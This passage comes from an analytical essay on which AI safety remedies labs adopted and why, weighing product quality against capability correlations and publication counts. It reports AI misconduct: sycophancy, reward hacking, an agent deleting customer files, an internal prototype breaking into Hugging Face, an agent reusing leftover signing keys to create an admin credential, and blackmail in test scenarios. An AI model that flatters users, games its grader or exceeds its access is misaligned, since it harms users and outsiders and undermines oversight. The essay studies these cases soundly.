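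These remarks predict the extremes fairly well. Learning from limited human judgement was among the first remedies to reach products, and remedies for side effects came last. They predict the details less well. The strongest wording was about the calibrated speech recogniser, yet labs have done little to calibrate language models. OpenAI released GPT-4 even though post-training had made it clearly less well calibrated.

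The authors also had an interest in the answer, because they wanted machine-learning researchers to take up these problems and practical value was a selling point. Four of the authors went on to work on RLHF, so the remark about semi-supervised RL may partly reflect what they wanted to build.

### How closely safety tests follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides a more systematic measure by examining whether safety benchmarks assess anything beyond general capability. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, labs will improve it in the ordinary course of building products.

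They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If $B$ is the table of rescaled scores and $PC_1$ holds the weights, the capability score of model $i$ is

$$c_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

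That single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. For each safety benchmark, the researchers compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking by safety, using Spearman's correlation. With $n$ models and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five models finish in the same order on both lists, except that the second and third swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, and $\rho$ is $1 - 12/120$, or 90%. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. The capability tests themselves correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

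They didn't organise their benchmarks around the 2016 list, so the pairing below is approximate.

| Nearest 2016 problem | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight, learning preferences | MT-Bench, conversation | 78.7% |
| Scalable oversight, learning preferences | Chatbot Arena, users' votes | 62.1% |
| Scalable oversight, work that is hard to check | GPQA, graduate-level science | 77.7% |
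| Scalable oversight, work that is hard to check | QuALITY, long reading passages | 88.8% |
| Distributional shift, accuracy | ImageNet-A, difficult natural photographs | 97.9% |
| Distributional shift, confidence | Calibration error on general-knowledge questions | 20.1% |
| Reward hacking, seeking approval | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Side effects, harm done on the way to a goal | MACHIAVELLI, text adventure games | −49.9% |

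For ImageNet-A, the measure of capability was accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The last two rows are only stand-ins. The study had no benchmark for agents that cheat their grader, for impact penalties or for safe exploration. It also left out the detection of unfamiliar inputs because that task had no well-established benchmark.

Higher scores mean safer behaviour here, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models flattered users more and behaved worse in the games. Ren and colleagues class MACHIAVELLI among the benchmarks with a low correlation, but −49.9% is a moderate negative correlation.

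The positive results fit the record well, since satisfying people's preferences and coping with unusual inputs both improve with capability, and labs made early progress on both. Calibration doesn't improve with capability in the same way. The Brier score, a different measure of confidence on the same questions, correlated with capability at 95.5% because it mixes calibration with accuracy. A lab that reported only the Brier score could present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one, which is the practice *Safetywashing* is named after.

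Labs' adoption of RLHF, which was standard by 2024, doesn't seem to have produced the correlation between preferences and capability. Among the study's base models, which had not gone through chat training, MT-Bench still correlated with capability at 64.2%, and some of the best base models beat many chat models. The figures for GPQA and QuALITY are less useful. Oversight researchers use these hard exams in their experiments, but a model's score on them doesn't show whether a weaker judge could supervise the model.

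A high correlation can also make a remedy less attractive. If every larger model handles unusual photographs better, a lab doesn't need a special method for them. Something close to this happened to the robustness methods that Taori and colleagues tested. The correlations are therefore a better guide to which problems shrink than to which remedies labs adopt.

### What labs publish, and why

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, 19 about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The remaining 11 fell into five other categories, and there were none on safety among many interacting agents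 or on control of models that may be misaligned.

The 2016 paper was one of seven main sources for these categories, but reward hacking, side effects and safe exploration have no category of their own. The counts are most informative about scalable oversight.

For each category, Delaney and colleagues considered how the research might help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its models more useful. RLHF did well on all three, and its largest benefit was that people found the models much more helpful. Debate and amplification fall into the same category but needed years more research. They predicted that companies would concentrate on methods like RLHF because the benefits would come sooner and with more certainty, and two years later that looks right.

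Interpretability fits less well, since its benefits to products are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and the study suggests that the company's values and history may explain why the topic ranks second. One forecast by Delaney and colleagues also looks too pessimistic. They expected companies to stay reluctant to build "model organisms" (deliberately misaligned models made for research), though they thought Anthropic might continue. Anthropic has since trained one on 80 flawed environments, and OpenAI helped Apollo Research give copies of o3 conflicting beliefs about their grader.

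The counts are rough. Stein-Perlman (2024) objected in *IAPS*, a post about the study, that counting papers doesn't measure their quality. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, listed papers from his team that the search had missed and said the human-feedback category was very broad. Oscar Delaney acknowledged the gaps but didn't add the papers, because doing so for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent.

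Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, made a larger count, covering five companies and six American universities up to March 2025. They found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. The companies' safety work was increasingly about alignment and testing before release. After adjusting for each institution's share of the authors, they also searched for particular risks by keyword:

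| Subject | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and factual or coding errors | 1.6% (24 of 1,527) | 0.8% (28 of 3,578) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 0.5% (8 of 1,527) | 1.5% (53 of 3,578) |

A customer notices a wrong answer, while misinformation and phishing mostly hurt the people who receive them. Companies published relatively more on errors and universities relatively more on misinformation, which fits the product-quality explanation. The numbers are small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words.

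### Did the problems that mattered most to users come first?

Labs took up the problems roughly in the order in which work on them improved products. They adopted broad training data and RLHF first, and both made models more useful almost immediately. Reward hacking became routine work after labs began training coding agents, whose users wanted working software, and side effects came last.

But there is a simpler explanation, because what models could do at each date would by itself predict nearly the same order. A chatbot that only writes text can't directly damage its surroundings, so side effects were hardly a concern for labs until their products could do things like delete files.

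With only five cases, a random guess about which problem came last would also have a one-in-five chance of being right. The dates depend on judgments made in hindsight, such as what counts as taking up a remedy. Developers were already training robots in simulators in 2016, so safe exploration would come first if those simulators counted.

Comparisons within one problem are better evidence because the models and the period stay roughly the same. Labs improved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs but have not documented detectors for them. The side-effects training that OpenAI described in late 2025 protected its own users' edits. OpenAI introduced its test for attacks on outsiders' systems only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

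Product quality doesn't explain Anthropic's work on blackmail by AI models. The training that reduced it became routine at the company, although the blackmail happened in invented scenarios and customers weren't complaining about it. Product quality, as defined here, excludes risks that users can't yet see. Broadening the definition because nobody wants to buy an assistant that might blackmail them would make the explanation circular again.

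### Did uptake follow damage to products?

Bearing on product quality often explains what labs took up. OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy after it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It trained Codex to leave users' edits alone after noticing that its models tended to undo them. The clearest example is GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests had given some warning, but it announced further safeguards only after customers had lost their files. That delay isn't conclusive evidence, since the deletions came partly from a different kind of mistake.

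RLHF spread without any accident, so a visible shortcoming like GPT-3's trouble with instructions can be enough.

The Hugging Face incident also complicates the timing, because OpenAI changed its monitoring and training within weeks even though the victim was another company and the model involved wasn't a product. Damage to outsiders can prompt a lab to act, at least when the damage becomes public.

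### Are products better guarded than research runs?

The same incident suggests that they were. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in mainly to an internal prototype, which lacked several safeguards that OpenAI's products have. Axios describes a separate test in which another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

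Part of the difference was deliberate, since classifiers that blocked hacking would have spoiled a test of hacking ability. Monitoring the agents' reasoning would not have spoiled the test, but OpenAI had mostly not used its monitors on research runs. OpenAI has since announced more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and further controls on access to model weights across its research infrastructure, citing the incident and the capabilities of its then-forthcoming Astra model.

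Anthropic watches its RL environments closely, and faults in those environments end up in the models that customers use. A one-off test of a prototype doesn't affect a product in this way, and both companies' tests went wrong in 2026.

### Other explanations

The six authors were unusually well placed to promote their ideas, which may explain why RLHF reached products so early. But having an influential author was not enough to get a method widely adopted. Amodei also co-wrote the papers that proposed amplification and debate and argued for constrained RL, and none of those methods became routine.

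The founders' beliefs may explain more about which subjects a lab studies. Strauss and colleagues trace company research on alignment partly to a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic risks, and partly to commercial motives. That would help explain Anthropic's work on blackmail and interpretability. The founders' influence may fade, however. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), which classified publications by title, found that the safety share of Anthropic's blog posts had been falling while OpenAI's rose. Its author acknowledges that Anthropic's product teams may simply have been posting more.

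A method's readiness for use matters more than the number of papers about it, and years of research do not always make a method ready. Safe exploration already had a large literature in 2016, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that a significant portion of AI safety papers concerned safe RL. Yet constrained RL has no documented use in a frontier model, while several of the "preliminary" ideas about reward hacking are now ordinary engineering.

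**Fit with language models.** Much of the 2016 agenda assumed agents that begin with no knowledge of the world, and research has moved away from them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 percentages probably rest on only a few dozen papers, but the change is large. Poor fit largely explains why impact penalties stayed in gridworlds. It doesn't explain what happened to constrained RL, since researchers at Peking University and Meta adapted it to language models with good results.

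The strongest rival to product quality as an explanation is that labs took up remedies that make attempts easy to score. RL needs a score for every attempt, and most of the remedies that spread provide one easily. A reward model can reuse one human choice across thousands of answers, and a program can check whether a user's edits are still in a file. An impact penalty is much harder to compute. The two explanations overlap, since labs want easy scoring largely to improve their products.

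Labs chose rubrics over debate, which is harder to run because it adds a critic and a judge to every attempt. Product quality alone doesn't explain that choice. Debate is meant to provide a reliable way to judge long reports or difficult research, and customers would value that highly. A remedy apparently needs to be practical to run and ready to use, as well as useful.

Sandboxes don't fit either explanation well, because they neither improve any particular answer nor produce a score. Labs use them mainly to make RL on agent tasks practical. The gaps in their isolation are where we would expect them if labs avoided safeguards that take effort or interfere with training. For example, a shared internal service saves effort and doesn't interfere with training until agents start leaving notes on it.

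Reward hacking shows that a problem's bearing on product quality predicts whether labs will work on it much better than whether they will solve it. Gleave (2025), who leads the research organisation FAR.AI, said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that AI companies had made significant efforts to remove reward hacking because it makes coding agents less useful. His own engineers still ran into it frequently. Labs had the motive, the money and several working methods, yet the Hugging Face break-in followed eight months later.

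Public failures have repeatedly changed what labs do, as happened with GPT-4o and Hugging Face. Law has influenced testing more than training, since labs use RLHF even though no law requires it. Delaney and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models, which gives companies a reason to develop such tests themselves and perhaps to make them easy to pass.

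The evidence favours a limited version of the product-quality explanation. Labs took up remedies that fit their existing methods and made their models more useful or cheaper to train. Product quality is much less helpful for explaining why one lab studies blackmail and another doesn't, or for predicting what a lab will do after a public accident.

### Should safety have to sell?

If commercial value decides what spreads, researchers could try to design for it. Gleave argues in a speech that, without widespread international regulation, safety techniques should be so good that everyone wants to use them. He holds up RLHF as the example to follow, because a company that refused to use it would be at a disadvantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lends this view some support. It describes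 doubts about the reliability and security of agents as leading obstacles to their adoption, so a company that removed those doubts could sell more agents.

Buyers would first have to be able to tell which model is safer. Gleave thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about whether it had finished a task, but they can't see how models compare on this. A lab that spends money on making its models more honest may therefore gain no customers by it.

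Ren and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. They want safety researchers to focus on problems that remain as models become more capable, because ordinary progress will probably solve the rest. A researcher who chooses projects for their commercial appeal could do work that a product team would have done anyway. The two positions are compatible in some cases. For example, protecting a grader from tampering makes a coding model more useful, and making models larger doesn't provide that protection by itself. But such cases may be too few to cover the serious risks.

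Harm to people who aren't customers is the harder objection. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab 10 units, is worth 4 to its customers and prevents 20 units of harm to others. Society gains 24 for a cost of 10, but the lab loses 6, so a lab that considers only its own accounts won't adopt the safeguard. If courts or regulators made the lab pay for a share $s$ of the harm, it would adopt the safeguard when

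$$4 + 20s > 10, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > 0.3$$

A technically better safeguard does not change this result unless it also lowers the cost or pleases customers more. The Singapore contributors reach a similar conclusion from actual cases. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

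Liability works only if someone discovers the harm, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic had made contact with by July 2026 had noticed its models' intrusions.
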